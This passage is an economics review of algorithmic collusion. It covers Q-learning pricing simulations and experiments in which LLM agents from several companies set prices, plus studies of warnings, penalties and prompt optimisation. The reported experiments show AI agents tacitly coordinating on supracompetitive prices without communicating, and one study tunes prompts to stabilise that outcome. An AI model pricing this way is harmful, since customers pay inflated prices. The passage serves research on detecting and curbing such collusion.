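Other simulations do find persistent high prices among algorithms without memory. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, use a two-player public goods game to explain how this happens. Each player starts with two dollars, and the pot grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2. With $g=1.8$, mutual cooperation pays 3.6 each and mutual defection pays 2 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3.8 and the cooperator gets 1.8. Each algorithm keeps only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

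Suppose both algorithms are cooperating and their estimates count only immediate payoffs. Their estimates for cooperation are near 3.6. Now and then one defects at random and earns 3.8, which raises its estimate for defection. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperation, the algorithm starts defecting regularly. The other then earns only 1.8 for cooperating and soon defects too.

When both defect, each earns 2, and their estimates for defection fall quickly. Their estimates for cooperation hardly change because they now seldom cooperate, so those estimates still mostly reflect the period of mutual cooperation. Soon both have a higher estimate for cooperation than for defection, and they return to cooperating at nearly the same time. Neither has cooperated against a defector long enough to learn how little that earns, and the cycle repeats.

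Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. They analyse it with a continuous approximation in which updates are small and frequent, and mostly assume that both algorithms start with the same estimates. Cooperation can then persist only if the exploration rate is below

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

The limit is about 67% for $g=1.8$ and 18% for $g=1.2$. Below it, the algorithms settle into mostly cooperating or mostly defecting, depending on their starting estimates. Above it, they always learn to defect.

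The cycle depends on chosen-action learning. In a simple pricing example from the same paper, two firms without costs charge either 0.5 or 2, and the cheaper one gets all the customers. Each earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and its rival earns nothing. A chosen-action learner charging 0.5 still has an estimate near 1 for a price of 2, left over from when both firms charged it. An algorithm that updates all its estimates works out after each period what the other price would have earned. While the rival charges 0.5, a price of 2 would earn nothing, so the estimate for 2 falls towards zero and the firm has no reason to return to that price.

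Banchio and Mantegazza prove that algorithms of this general type learn the dominant strategy, if one exists, when they update all their estimates at the same speed. This holds whatever learning method the other players use, as long as all of them keep exploring a little.

Their analysis also explains a simulation that John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes published in 2022. Two firms with a cost of 2 chose from 100 prices up to 10, and always charged the price with the highest estimated value. The one-round equilibria were at prices of about 2.03 and 2.13. Prices ended up above the competitive level when the firms updated only the value of the price they had charged, but were competitive when they updated the values of all prices. The market was the same in both cases, so the learning rule alone caused the difference.

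To update all its estimates, a firm has to know its rival's price and how customers would have reacted to prices it did not charge. Less knowledge may be enough to reduce collusion, since Asker and his co-authors found substantially less of it when the algorithms used only the fact that demand falls as the price rises.

Auction organisers can give bidding algorithms information that trial and error alone doesn't provide. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulated two bidders who both valued an item at 1, in 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each. When winners paid their own bids and bidders learned only whether they had won, the average bid settled at about 0.24. When losers also learned the winning bid, they could work out what any other bid would have earned, and bidding became highly competitive. Google started giving bidders this kind of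 information in 2019, when it changed its display-advertising auctions so that winners pay their own bids.

### Whether more exploration would end it

The algorithms of Calvano and colleagues also use chosen-action learning, yet their versions without memory priced almost competitively. This is likely because they start by choosing entirely at random and explore for hundreds of thousands of periods, whereas the algorithms of Asker, Fershtman and Pakes never choose at random. An algorithm that never chooses at random can still try several prices if its starting estimates are very high, because each price does worse than estimated and the algorithm moves on to another. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues call this mechanical exploration in *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply to Asker and his co-authors. They maintain that chosen-action learners learn genuinely collusive strategies when they explore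 at random.

In 2023, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin simulated firms that buy, store and sell energy, and found high prices. They raised a broader objection, arguing that such "seemingly collusive" outcomes come from too little exploration by the algorithms.

For algorithms without memory, the evidence suggests that exploration undermines cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza's formula gives an exploration rate above which cooperation cannot last. In simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues, the collusion index of such algorithms first fell as exploration increased, then rose again at high exploration rates, but only because random prices are high on average.

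The objection is weaker for algorithms that remember past prices. In the model of Calvano and colleagues, the collusion index tended to be highest when the algorithms explored extensively and learned slowly, and the algorithms played best replies more often when they explored more. When the researchers gave three firms more time to explore and a lower learning rate, the index rose from 0.64 to about 0.75. The index should have fallen if collusion in this model resulted only from too little exploration.

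Real firms could also choose how much their algorithms explore. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) studies two players who each pick a fixed exploration rate for an algorithm without memory and then collect its long-run average payoff. In every equilibrium, both earn more than in the one-round equilibrium. But each has a reason to explore more than is best for the two together. An algorithm that explores more learns sooner that defecting earns more, and can exploit its rival until the rival learns this too. Letting firms choose their exploration rates therefore weakens collusion without eliminating it.

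In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion. They had two designers each choose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor, with ten possible values per setting. They simulated all one million pairs of choices 40 times, for 40,000 rounds each time. The only equilibrium between the designers led to prices slightly above the competitive level. Very high prices required settings that the designers would have to choose jointly, which the researchers regard as a form of explicit collusion.

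The two studies are compatible, since both find some profit above the competitive level when firms choose separately. The gain may be smaller in the second study partly because it counts profits from the first round onwards, including rounds when the algorithms lose profit by exploring. Calvano and colleagues looked only at what the algorithms did after they had finished learning, which leaves out those losses.

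Learning time is a problem for all of these models. *Artificial Collusion*, an article in *Management Science*, objects that Q-learning takes too long to reach collusive equilibria to be relevant to a firm. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that hundreds of thousands of periods would take several years even if each lasted only a few minutes. Training algorithms in advance only partly helps, because coordination is specific to the pair that learned it. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained algorithms with new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

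### Taking turns

In all the pricing simulations described so far, both firms set their prices at the same time. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, considers this unlikely in real markets and has the firms take turns instead. One changes its price in odd periods and the other in even periods, so each price lasts two periods. Calvano and colleagues argue that keeping a price fixed like this is unrealistic because software can change prices very quickly, and they warn that the fixed prices may themselves make coordination easier.

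Klein's firms sell identical products at no cost, and the cheaper one sells $1-p$ units at a price of $p$. If both charge the same price, they split the sales. The monopoly price is 0.5, which gives each firm 0.125 per period. A firm sees only its rival's current price before it chooses. Because its own price then lasts for two periods, the new estimate in the learning formula becomes

$$\pi_t+\delta\,\pi_{t+1}+\delta^2\max_{p'}Q(s',p')$$

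where $\pi_t$ is the profit before the rival responds and $\pi_{t+1}$ the profit afterwards.

The competitive benchmark changes when firms take turns setting prices. With simultaneous pricing, the competitive profit in this market is zero or close to it. With alternating prices and firms that care enough about the future, pricing at cost is no longer stable in every situation, because a firm can gain by raising its price and waiting for the other to follow. Klein's competitive benchmark is a cycle in which the firms undercut each other step by step until one jumps back up to a high price. If the possible prices are very close together, this cycle earns each firm about 0.083 per period. A collusion index with a baseline of zero profit would be 0.67 for this competitive cycle.

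The algorithms exceeded this stricter benchmark. With only a few possible prices, they often settled on a fixed high price and punished deviations from it. As the number of possible prices grew, their prices increasingly moved in cycles, though the average stayed above the competitive level. These cycles were generally not equilibria, so a better algorithm could have exploited them. Adding more possible prices has a milder effect when the algorithms set prices simultaneously. When Calvano and colleagues raised the number from 15 to 100, the index fell from 0.85 to 0.7.

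### Updating at random times

Conjeaud and colleagues study the range between fully simultaneous and fully independent timing. They keep the demand model of Calvano and colleagues but let time run continuously. Each firm has a Poisson clock, which ticks at random moments with a fixed average frequency, regardless of when it last ticked. When a firm's clock ticks, it updates its price, and the other firm updates at the same moment with probability $q$. The firms always update together when $q=1$ and never do when $q=0$.

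The parameter $q$ could represent the share of events, such as surges in website traffic, that affect both firms. It could also represent how reliably one firm's software detects a rival's price change and responds at once. If sellers submit prices through a marketplace platform, the platform could control $q$.

Conjeaud and colleagues compared three kinds of information. In the first, the algorithms have no memory and no information about their rival. In the second, each algorithm is given its own last price and the rival's average price since its own last update. The third replaces that average with the rival's current price. The learning formula uses the average profit since the firm's last update. When $q=1$, the second and third versions are the same as the model of Calvano and colleagues.

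The algorithms without memory chose from 20 prices and explored at a constant rate, and the results are averages over 100 runs. At any given exploration rate, the collusion index was higher when the firms updated together more often. At $q=0$, the index was comparable to its value at the competitive outcome, which can be as high as 0.043 on this set of prices.

Independent timing breaks the cycle at the point where both firms would return to high prices. Suppose both are charging a low price and their estimates of its profitability have fallen. The firm that updates first switches to a high price. The other keeps its low price until its own next update, so the first firm loses customers and learns that the high price is unprofitable.

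To test this explanation, Conjeaud and colleagues ran two algorithms, each choosing between two prices, for 100,000 simultaneous updates and then had them update at independent times. Before the switch, the algorithms kept returning to high prices together. Afterwards their estimates steadily declined, and they eventually charged the low price most of the time. The paper shows one representative run, which illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it works this way.

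For the two versions with memory, each firm could choose from 15 prices and made about a million updates. Conjeaud and colleagues adjusted the run length so that the number of updates and the final exploration rate were the same for every $q$. Without this adjustment, firms that updated together more often would also have had more chances to learn.

They measured punishment as well as profit. After training, they forced price cuts and recorded both firms' next 30 prices. They did the same with algorithms that had updated only once, whose behaviour still depended on random starting values. A clustering program then grouped similar price patterns, even if they unfolded at different speeds. If the program could separate the trained algorithms from the untrained ones, the trained algorithms had probably learned a recognisable response.

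| What the firm sees | Firms always update together | Firms update independently |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | High prices if exploration is low | About competitive |
| Rival's average price | High prices with punishment | Hardly any punishment, profits barely above random pricing |
| Rival's current price | High prices with punishment | High prices with punishment |

Comparing the results for average and current prices suggests that much of the effect of timing on algorithms with memory comes from poorer information. With independent clocks, the rival makes no update between two of a firm's own updates half of the time, one update a quarter of the time, and two or more the remaining quarter. When the rival does update in between, the average mixes old and new prices, so a price cut can look like a smaller cut or a return to a normal price. A firm that sees the current price can still respond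 to the actual cut, though at a random time.

In the average-price condition, prices stay above the competitive level even with independent timing. The index is "barely above" that of algorithms playing randomly, but random pricing is far from competitive in this market, with an index of about 0.5 on the grid of Calvano and colleagues. Customers would therefore probably pay too much, even though the algorithms hardly punish price cuts. Conjeaud and colleagues conclude that platforms should publish averages instead of current prices to prevent collusion. Their results support this advice as a way to prevent punishment, but less clearly as a way to make prices competitive.

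The results with memory also rest on only ten runs for each value of $q$, compared with 1,000 sessions per setting in the 2020 study. The paper's main text reports ten forced price cuts per run, but its appendix reports five. The contrast between the two information conditions is large enough that these problems probably do not matter much, but the exact value of $q$ at which punishment appears is uncertain. All the runs involve two identical firms that update equally often and use the same algorithm.

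Petrol markets offer a rough comparison. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day. Germany publishes station prices without requiring simultaneous changes. Conjeaud and colleagues cite research that found higher prices and tacit collusion under the Australian rule and more competition under the German system. Their model predicts a difference in this direction, but the two countries' markets differ in many other ways, and the Australian rule long predates the spread of learning algorithms.

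### Two meanings of "asynchronous"

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes call chosen-action learning asynchronous. Conjeaud and colleagues use the word for firms that change their prices at different times. For algorithms without memory, the first kind of asynchrony makes high prices possible and the second removes them:

| | Firms update together | Firms update independently |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen-action learning | High prices if exploration is low | About competitive |
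| Updating all values | Competitive | Not tested in these studies |

In August 2026, Conjeaud attributed collusion to "the asynchronous nature of Q-learning's updating" in his paper on exploration, while his paper with Abel and Kalogeratos concluded that "asynchrony hampers collusion". Both statements are correct, but they refer to different kinds of asynchrony. A reader looking for the effect of asynchronous updating could cite either paper for the wrong claim, or conflate it with results from spatial games, in which agents that update at different times usually cooperate more.

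### Random demand and hidden prices

A firm whose sales fall may not know whether a rival has undercut it or customers have stopped buying. Calvano and colleagues tested part of this problem in 2020 by making overall demand random. The algorithms set their prices without knowing the level of demand, but they could still see each other's past prices. The collusion index fell from 0.85 to 0.8 with moderate variation in demand and to 0.7 with larger variation.

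The index fell further, to below 0.6, when one firm entered and left the market at random, staying for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 periods. Punishments became mild, and price cuts were profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases. This may be partly because the extra situations enlarged the table of estimates that the algorithms had to learn.

In their 2021 paper *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, the same four economists simulated firms that choose how much to produce instead of setting prices, with demand that varies at random. The set-up comes from a 1984 model by Edward Green and Robert Porter, in which firms see the market price but not what their rivals do. A low price can mean that a rival has produced too much or that demand is weak. The algorithms still learned to collude, so collusion does not require exact knowledge of a rival's actions.

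This seems to conflict with the fragile collusion that Conjeaud and colleagues found when firms see only average prices. One difference is that firms in the 2021 model act at the same time and see the same market price, so they can start and end a price war together even if they misread that price. With independent clocks, each firm averages its rival's prices over a different stretch of time, so one may see a price cut while the other sees nothing unusual. Publishing the same average to both firms at fixed times would show whether this difference explains the results. If it does, a platform that tries to prevent coordination by replacing current prices with a shared daily average might restore some of it.

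## Language models that set prices

A language model can set prices without the long training that Q-learning needs. A firm describes its product, shows the model its recent sales and asks for a price. This answers the objection that pricing algorithms learn too slowly to matter, but it adds design choices, such as the wording of the instructions and which model to use.

### The first experiment

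Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put LLM agents into the two-firm market of Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the joint monopoly price about 1.92. The firms set prices simultaneously in each of 300 periods. Before every decision, an agent receives its cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and a record of both firms' prices and its own sales and profit over the last 100 periods. It is not given the demand formula or told that its rival is a computer program, and the two agents cannot exchange messages.

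Language models retain no information between queries, so each agent also writes its plans and insights into two text files, which it rereads in the next period. In a market with a single seller, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with these files, but in only 6 of 12 without them. Fish and colleagues also multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, since a model might treat a price of 1.50 differently from one of 15.

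The study used GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the monopoly price when it had no competitor. Claude 2.1 refused to continue setting prices in two of its three test runs.

The main experiment, from December 2023 and January 2024, compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. Both prompts make long-run profit the top priority. The first, here called the profit prompt, adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the sales prompt, encourages risky or aggressive experiments and adds that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

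In the last 50 periods, prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. With the sales prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the collusion index was about 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were significantly higher, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits were close to the monopoly maximum. When Fish and colleagues asked, agents with either prompt answered that lower prices sell more, so the sales prompt gave them no new information. It is still unclear which words caused the difference, because the sales prompt also encourages risky experiments and warns against settling on a strategy too early.

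In auctions, the prompt's wording determined whether the agents seemed to collude. Two agents bid on an item they valued equally, and the winner paid its own bid. When the prompt mentioned that lower bids bring higher profits, each agent earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction. When it mentioned that higher bids win more often, the agents bid nearly the full value and earned 0.6%.

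### The same prompts on newer models

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt runs with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The average price was 1.79 and the collusion index was about 0.43. Prices were still above the competitive level, but profits were much further from the monopoly level than with GPT-4. The researchers did not repeat the sales prompt, so these runs do not show whether the newer model is as sensitive to the prompt's wording.

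In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested both prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1, with 21 runs each. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, which exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs. With the sales prompt, the average price was below the competitive level, and prices exceeded that level in only 29% of runs. This reverses the original finding that both prompts lead to prices above the competitive level.

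### Fear of price wars

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one, and agents with the profit prompt wrote about 60% of the 221.

The researchers then tested whether an agent's written plan affects its prices. They returned to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and asked for a new price. The new price was on average 0.039 higher than the original, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. The researchers erased the insights in both tests, so the erasure cannot explain why prices rose in one and fell in the other. An agent's written plan therefore influences its next price. It is less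 certain how much fear of price wars contributed to the high prices in the main experiment, because the agents rarely wrote about price wars.

Fish and colleagues also estimated how agents respond to a rival's price. When the rival's price fell by 10 cents, an agent with the profit prompt lowered its own price by about 1 cent in the next period, and an agent with the sales prompt lowered its price by about 0.2 cents. Part of the change carried over into later periods. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

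As with Q-learning, though, the response may just be ordinary competition. Under the demand formula, a firm that always chose the most profitable immediate reply would lower its price by about 4 cents after a rival's 10-cent cut, and these agents lowered theirs by less. The estimates are averages over everyday price movements, so the agents may react more strongly to large cuts. Forcing one agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learning, would show whether undercutting costs the firm more than it gains.

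### Random demand and unequal firms

The results changed little when demand varied at random. But the variation moved a firm's sales by only about 3% at a price of 1.69, and agents could still see each other's prices. Fish and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt saying that market conditions keep changing. The check therefore shows that prices stay high with a little noise, but not what happens when agents cannot tell why their sales have fallen.

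Prices also stayed above the competitive level when one firm's product was better than the other's, in 12 runs per prompt.

When one agent had the profit prompt and its rival had the sales prompt, both still charged prices above the competitive level. The agent with the sales prompt charged less and earned more. The agent with the profit prompt charged less than it would have against a rival with the same prompt, but the difference was too small to remove its rival's advantage.

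### When the two agents differ

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asked whether high prices survive larger differences between agents. They began with a mathematical model in which firms use a grim-trigger strategy. Both charge a high price until one of them undercuts, then charge the competitive price for good. Let $\pi^C$ be a firm's profit while both keep the high price, $\pi^D$ its profit in the period when it undercuts, and $\pi^N$ its competitive profit. If the rival notices an undercut with probability $\rho$, keeping the high price pays when the firm's discount factor is at least

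$$\bar\delta=\frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^C+\rho\,(\pi^C-\pi^N)}$$

In the market of Calvano and colleagues, two firms charging the monopoly price earn 0.34 each per period. A firm that drops to the competitive price earns 0.37 for one period and, if its rival notices, 0.22 per period afterwards. If the rival always notices, a discount factor of about 0.2 is enough to deter the price cut. If the rival notices half the time, the discount factor must be about 0.35, and if it never notices, no discount factor below 1 is enough. These thresholds assume that firms can choose only these two prices. A firm free to choose the most profitable cut would earn 0.41 for one period, which raises the threshold from about 0.2 to about 0.4 when the rival always notices.

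Keppo and colleagues then ran experiments with agents based on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. "Patient" agents had a discount factor of 0.95 in their prompt, and "myopic" agents had a discount factor of 0. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods. The January 2026 version of the paper gives these results for two firms:

| Pair | Price | Above competitive price | Periods until prices converged |
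|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two myopic agents | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| Patient and myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One cannot see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| LLM and frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% | Never |
| LLM and adaptive Q-learner | 1.58 | 8% | Never |

The paper concludes that differences between agents make collusion fragile, except for differences in model size. In the runs with two model sizes, the larger model tended to set a stable price that the smaller one learned to follow.

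The patience results do not show that a difference in patience itself causes the harm. The mixed pair's price was 1.62, close to 1.64, the midpoint between the price with two patient agents and the price with two myopic agents. One myopic agent therefore seems to have about half the effect of two. The comparison for access to prices is incomplete because no condition paired two agents without access.

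The model would also predict no lasting collusion in either of these mixed pairs, yet prices were 10% and 7% above the competitive level. The stopping rule may partly explain this. It ended a run once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, even if both were still moving. Pairs of one patient and one myopic agent met this condition after 141 periods on average, so their prices may still have been falling.

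Another possible explanation for the Q-learning results is that an unfamiliar partner is enough to cause the breakdown, whether or not it is a language model. Keppo and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learners together and then matched one of them with an LLM. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained Q-learners new Q-learning partners, the collusion index also collapsed at first. At the exploration rate that Keppo and colleagues report, a Q-learner makes only about 250 random choices in its entire training, compared with about 250,000 in the setting that Calvano and colleagues study closely. The 2% and 8% figures use the lower of the two prices in period 1,000, which makes these pairs look more competitive than an average would.

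### A price rise that lowers profit

Keppo and colleagues repeated some conditions with GPT-5-mini, running each five times. Differences between agents again weakened collusion, as measured by price. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, compared with 36% for a patient agent paired with a myopic one and 42% when one agent could not see its rival's past prices.

Measured by profit, the conclusion reverses. The patient agents' average price of 2.31 was well above the monopoly price, so they lost many customers. If both firms charge the average price, the demand formula gives these approximate collusion indices:

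| GPT-5-mini pair | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| Patient and myopic | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| Unequal access to prices | 2.09 | 0.83 |

Both customers and firms were better off when the agents differed. The GPT-5-mini results therefore confirm that collusion is fragile if the outcome measure is price, but not if it is profit.

### Setting patience with a prompt

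A Q-learning program uses the discount factor directly in its calculations, whereas a language model receives it as an instruction in the prompt and may interpret it in various ways. At the two extremes, DeepSeek-R1 behaved as theory predicts, with patient pairs charging high prices and myopic pairs charging the competitive price.

Pairs of GPT-5-mini agents prompted to be myopic charged about 1.05, barely above cost. Either agent could have more than tripled its immediate profit by raising its price to about 1.33 while its rival stayed at 1.05. The prompt evidently made the agents cut prices without making them maximise short-term profit.

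Fish and colleagues found that a vaguer instruction had hardly any effect on prices. When they told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the instruction. However, the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. The instruction was meant to make the future matter less to the agents, but it may have drawn their attention to it.

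Intermediate discount factors would better test whether agents weigh future profits. In the grim-trigger model, firms can sustain the monopoly price with a discount factor of 0.6 but not 0.1. If agents changed their prices only when the prompt contained an extreme value such as 0, they would probably be responding more to the wording than to the incentives.

### Three, four and five firms

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient agents. With three firms, the price rose to 36% above the competitive level, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. But they compared all these prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two firms. The competitive price falls as firms enter, while the joint monopoly price rises because each extra product attracts some new customers. Calculating both benchmarks separately for each number of firms gives:

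| Firms | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above competitive price | Share of the way to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | 26% |

Prices still fall beyond three firms, but the five-firm price no longer looks almost competitive. It is also an underestimate, because these runs never converged and the figure is again the lowest price in the last period. Convergence is harder to reach with more firms, because every pair of prices has to stay within 5% of each other.

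The rise at three firms is larger than published, and the agents appear to have found the monopoly price exactly. But with three firms and these settings the monopoly price is 2.00, so the agents may have just settled on a round number. Multiplying all prices by 3.2, as Fish and colleagues did in some runs, would move the monopoly price to 6.40 and help separate the two explanations.

### Models from four companies

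Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, filled four-firm markets with inexpensive models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI, each with as little reasoning as its settings allowed. The agents had a shortened version of the profit prompt and saw the last 20 periods. Lee tested eleven combinations, with 20 runs of 200 periods each, in September 2026. Lee did not stop runs early, because pilot runs had shown that prices sometimes change late and that this affects some models more than others. The table gives averages for eight of the combinations:

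| Models in the market | Collusion index | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The GPT-5 nano market has the lowest index and the highest price. Its agents mostly drifted to prices so high that they lost their customers. A reader who looked only at profits could mistake this for fierce competition.

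Some models can keep prices high with four firms, since the Claude and Gemini markets in Lee's experiment earned most of the possible monopoly gain. The price decline at four firms in Keppo and colleagues' experiment may therefore be specific to the model they used. Lee did not run two-firm markets, so the results don't show whether adding firms also lowered prices for Claude and Gemini.

Mixing models had no consistent effect. Gemini and DeepSeek together scored above the average of their separate markets, while Claude and DeepSeek scored below theirs. Lee attributes this to the models' opening prices and the prices at which they stop adjusting. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. All the models adjusted their prices during the first 30 periods, but then Gemini and Claude almost stopped, so a market with Gemini tended to settle at a higher price. The individual differences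 are uncertain because Lee compared seven mixtures. The evidence is strongest for the market with all four models, in which half of the runs ended near the competitive price.

Two GPT-5 nano agents were enough to keep most markets from reaching stable prices. For each model they were paired with, prices stabilized in at most 3 of 20 runs. Mixtures without GPT-5 nano stabilized about as often as markets with a single model.

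### High prices and collusive strategies

Lee's data also show that high prices can persist with little punishment. After period 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time. Claude agents did so 18% of the time. DeepSeek agents took advantage of this in markets they shared with Gemini, charging 1.79 on average while Gemini charged 1.85, and earned more as a result.

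A larger cut could be much more profitable. If three firms charge the monopoly price of 2.05 and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth firm's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 as long as the others do not react.

In four of the 20 Gemini markets, all the agents stayed at their opening price of 3.00. This was higher than a profit-maximizing cartel would charge, and each agent earned about 0.03, less than half the competitive profit. Any one of them could have earned about 0.54 by cutting its price to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00. In their notes, however, the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium from which no firm would want to deviate.

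Keppo and colleagues argue that prices matter more than the process behind them, because high prices harm customers. This is reasonable for judging whether customers are paying too much now, but if the agents don't punish each other for cutting prices, high prices may not last after a switch to better agents.

When pricing rules are written in advance, researchers can see the strategy. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), people or language models filled in a form like those that commercial pricing tools offer online sellers. Each rule specified a starting price, how to respond after making or losing the last sale, and what to do about prices outside the allowed range. Two rules then competed for 50 periods, taking turns changing their prices, and the seller with the lower price made the sale.

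Reasoning models set substantially higher prices than people did, while other models set low prices. Many of the reasoning models wrote tit-for-tat rules, whereas the others more often wrote rules that undercut the rival. A tit-for-tat rule follows a rival's price cut, so the rival soon loses the advantage of undercutting. Such a rule is better evidence of a collusive strategy than a high price alone, and researchers can test it against any of the 67,068 distinct rules the form allows.

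Reasoning does not seem necessary for high prices when a model chooses each price itself, since Lee's Claude and Gemini agents reached high prices with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum.

### Warnings, penalties and optimised prompts

Garra tested three ways to bring prices down, with seven runs of each per prompt. The first warned the agents in the prompt that the market was under observation. The second left the prompt unchanged but reduced the agents' profits by a penalty that grew the longer they overcharged. The third added another seller, which chose random prices around 1.47.

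| Intervention | Price, profit prompt | Price, sales prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The penalty worked even though agents saw only their reduced profits, without explanation. The third seller had the largest effect, but it also took customers from the other two, so part of its effect came from ordinary competition. With the warning or the penalty, the gap between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant, but seven runs are too few to conclude that it had disappeared.

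Other studies disagree about how well written instructions work. When Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, prices fell from 2.31 to 1.04, almost to cost. In *Institutional AI* (2026), firms chose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee, a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion in that study, but outside enforcement did. The study also included GPT-5-mini among its models, so the choice of model does not fully explain the disagreement. The wording of the instruction and the type of market also differed.

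Instructions can also make high prices more stable. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), two GPT-5.2 agents set prices in four markets for 30 periods each. A language model then read the records and rewrote the agents' shared instructions, and the process repeated for three rounds. The final instructions included advice to keep a stable discount relative to the competitor's price and avoid charging the same price.

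Prices became steadier, and each firm's profit moved closer to its monopoly benchmark (p = 0.03), but total profit did not change significantly. The evidence is modest because Tian studied few markets and compared several rounds and measures. The rewriting also aimed to increase the two firms' combined profit, and both firms received the same text. The setup therefore resembles two firms hiring the same pricing consultant and does not show that firms would reach the same result by optimising their prompts separately.

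### Which design choices researchers have varied

Prompt wording and the choice of model have produced the clearest reversals. Several other choices have had only one test:

| Design choice | Change tested | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Profit or sales, warnings, bans on collusion | Can reverse it |
| Model | Different companies, sizes and generations | Can reverse it |
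| Similarity of agents | Different models, prompts, patience or algorithms | Depends on the agents and the outcome measure |
| Number of firms | Two to five, with one model | Peak at three, then lower prices |
| Access to rivals' prices | Removed for one of two firms | Lower prices |
| Random demand | Shocks of about 3% of sales | Little change |
| Product quality | One better product | Prices still supracompetitive |
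| Timing of price changes | No comparison in these studies | Unknown |

Firms set prices simultaneously in the experiments by Fish, Keppo, Garra, Lee, Tian and their respective colleagues, and take turns in the experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues. None of these experiments compares different timings in the same market or has LLM agents change prices at irregular times. Keppo and colleagues mention that real firms update prices at different frequencies, but do not test this.

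The omission matters because Conjeaud and colleagues found that independent timing made Q-learners without memory price competitively. Those learners return to high prices because of outdated estimates in a table. LLM agents have no such table, so the same mechanism is unlikely to apply directly to them. Irregular timing could still affect the first few dozen periods, when Lee's agents undercut each other before their prices stopped changing. If one agent reacted several times before its rival could respond, prices might settle at a different level. An experiment could test this by querying each agent at random times while keeping the prompt, market and total number of decisions the same.

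## How the game is described to a language model

An LLM agent knows the game only from a text description, so rewording that description can change how the agent plays even if every rule and payoff stays the same, much as the wording of pricing prompts changed prices. A program that plays tit-for-tat plays the same way however the rules are worded, because it never reads them.

*Strategic behavior of large language models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 responded strongly to the story around a game but reasoned little about its structure, while GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 responded to both.

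Repeating the game can then magnify a small difference in how agents respond to their instructions. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that GPT-4 never cooperated again once its opponent had defected. Suppose two agents that behave this way play ten rounds, and each has a 1% chance per round of defecting without provocation. They cooperate on about 91% of moves. If a different wording raises that chance by 9 points, to 10%, their cooperation rate falls by about 49 points, to 42%.

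### One persona in three formats

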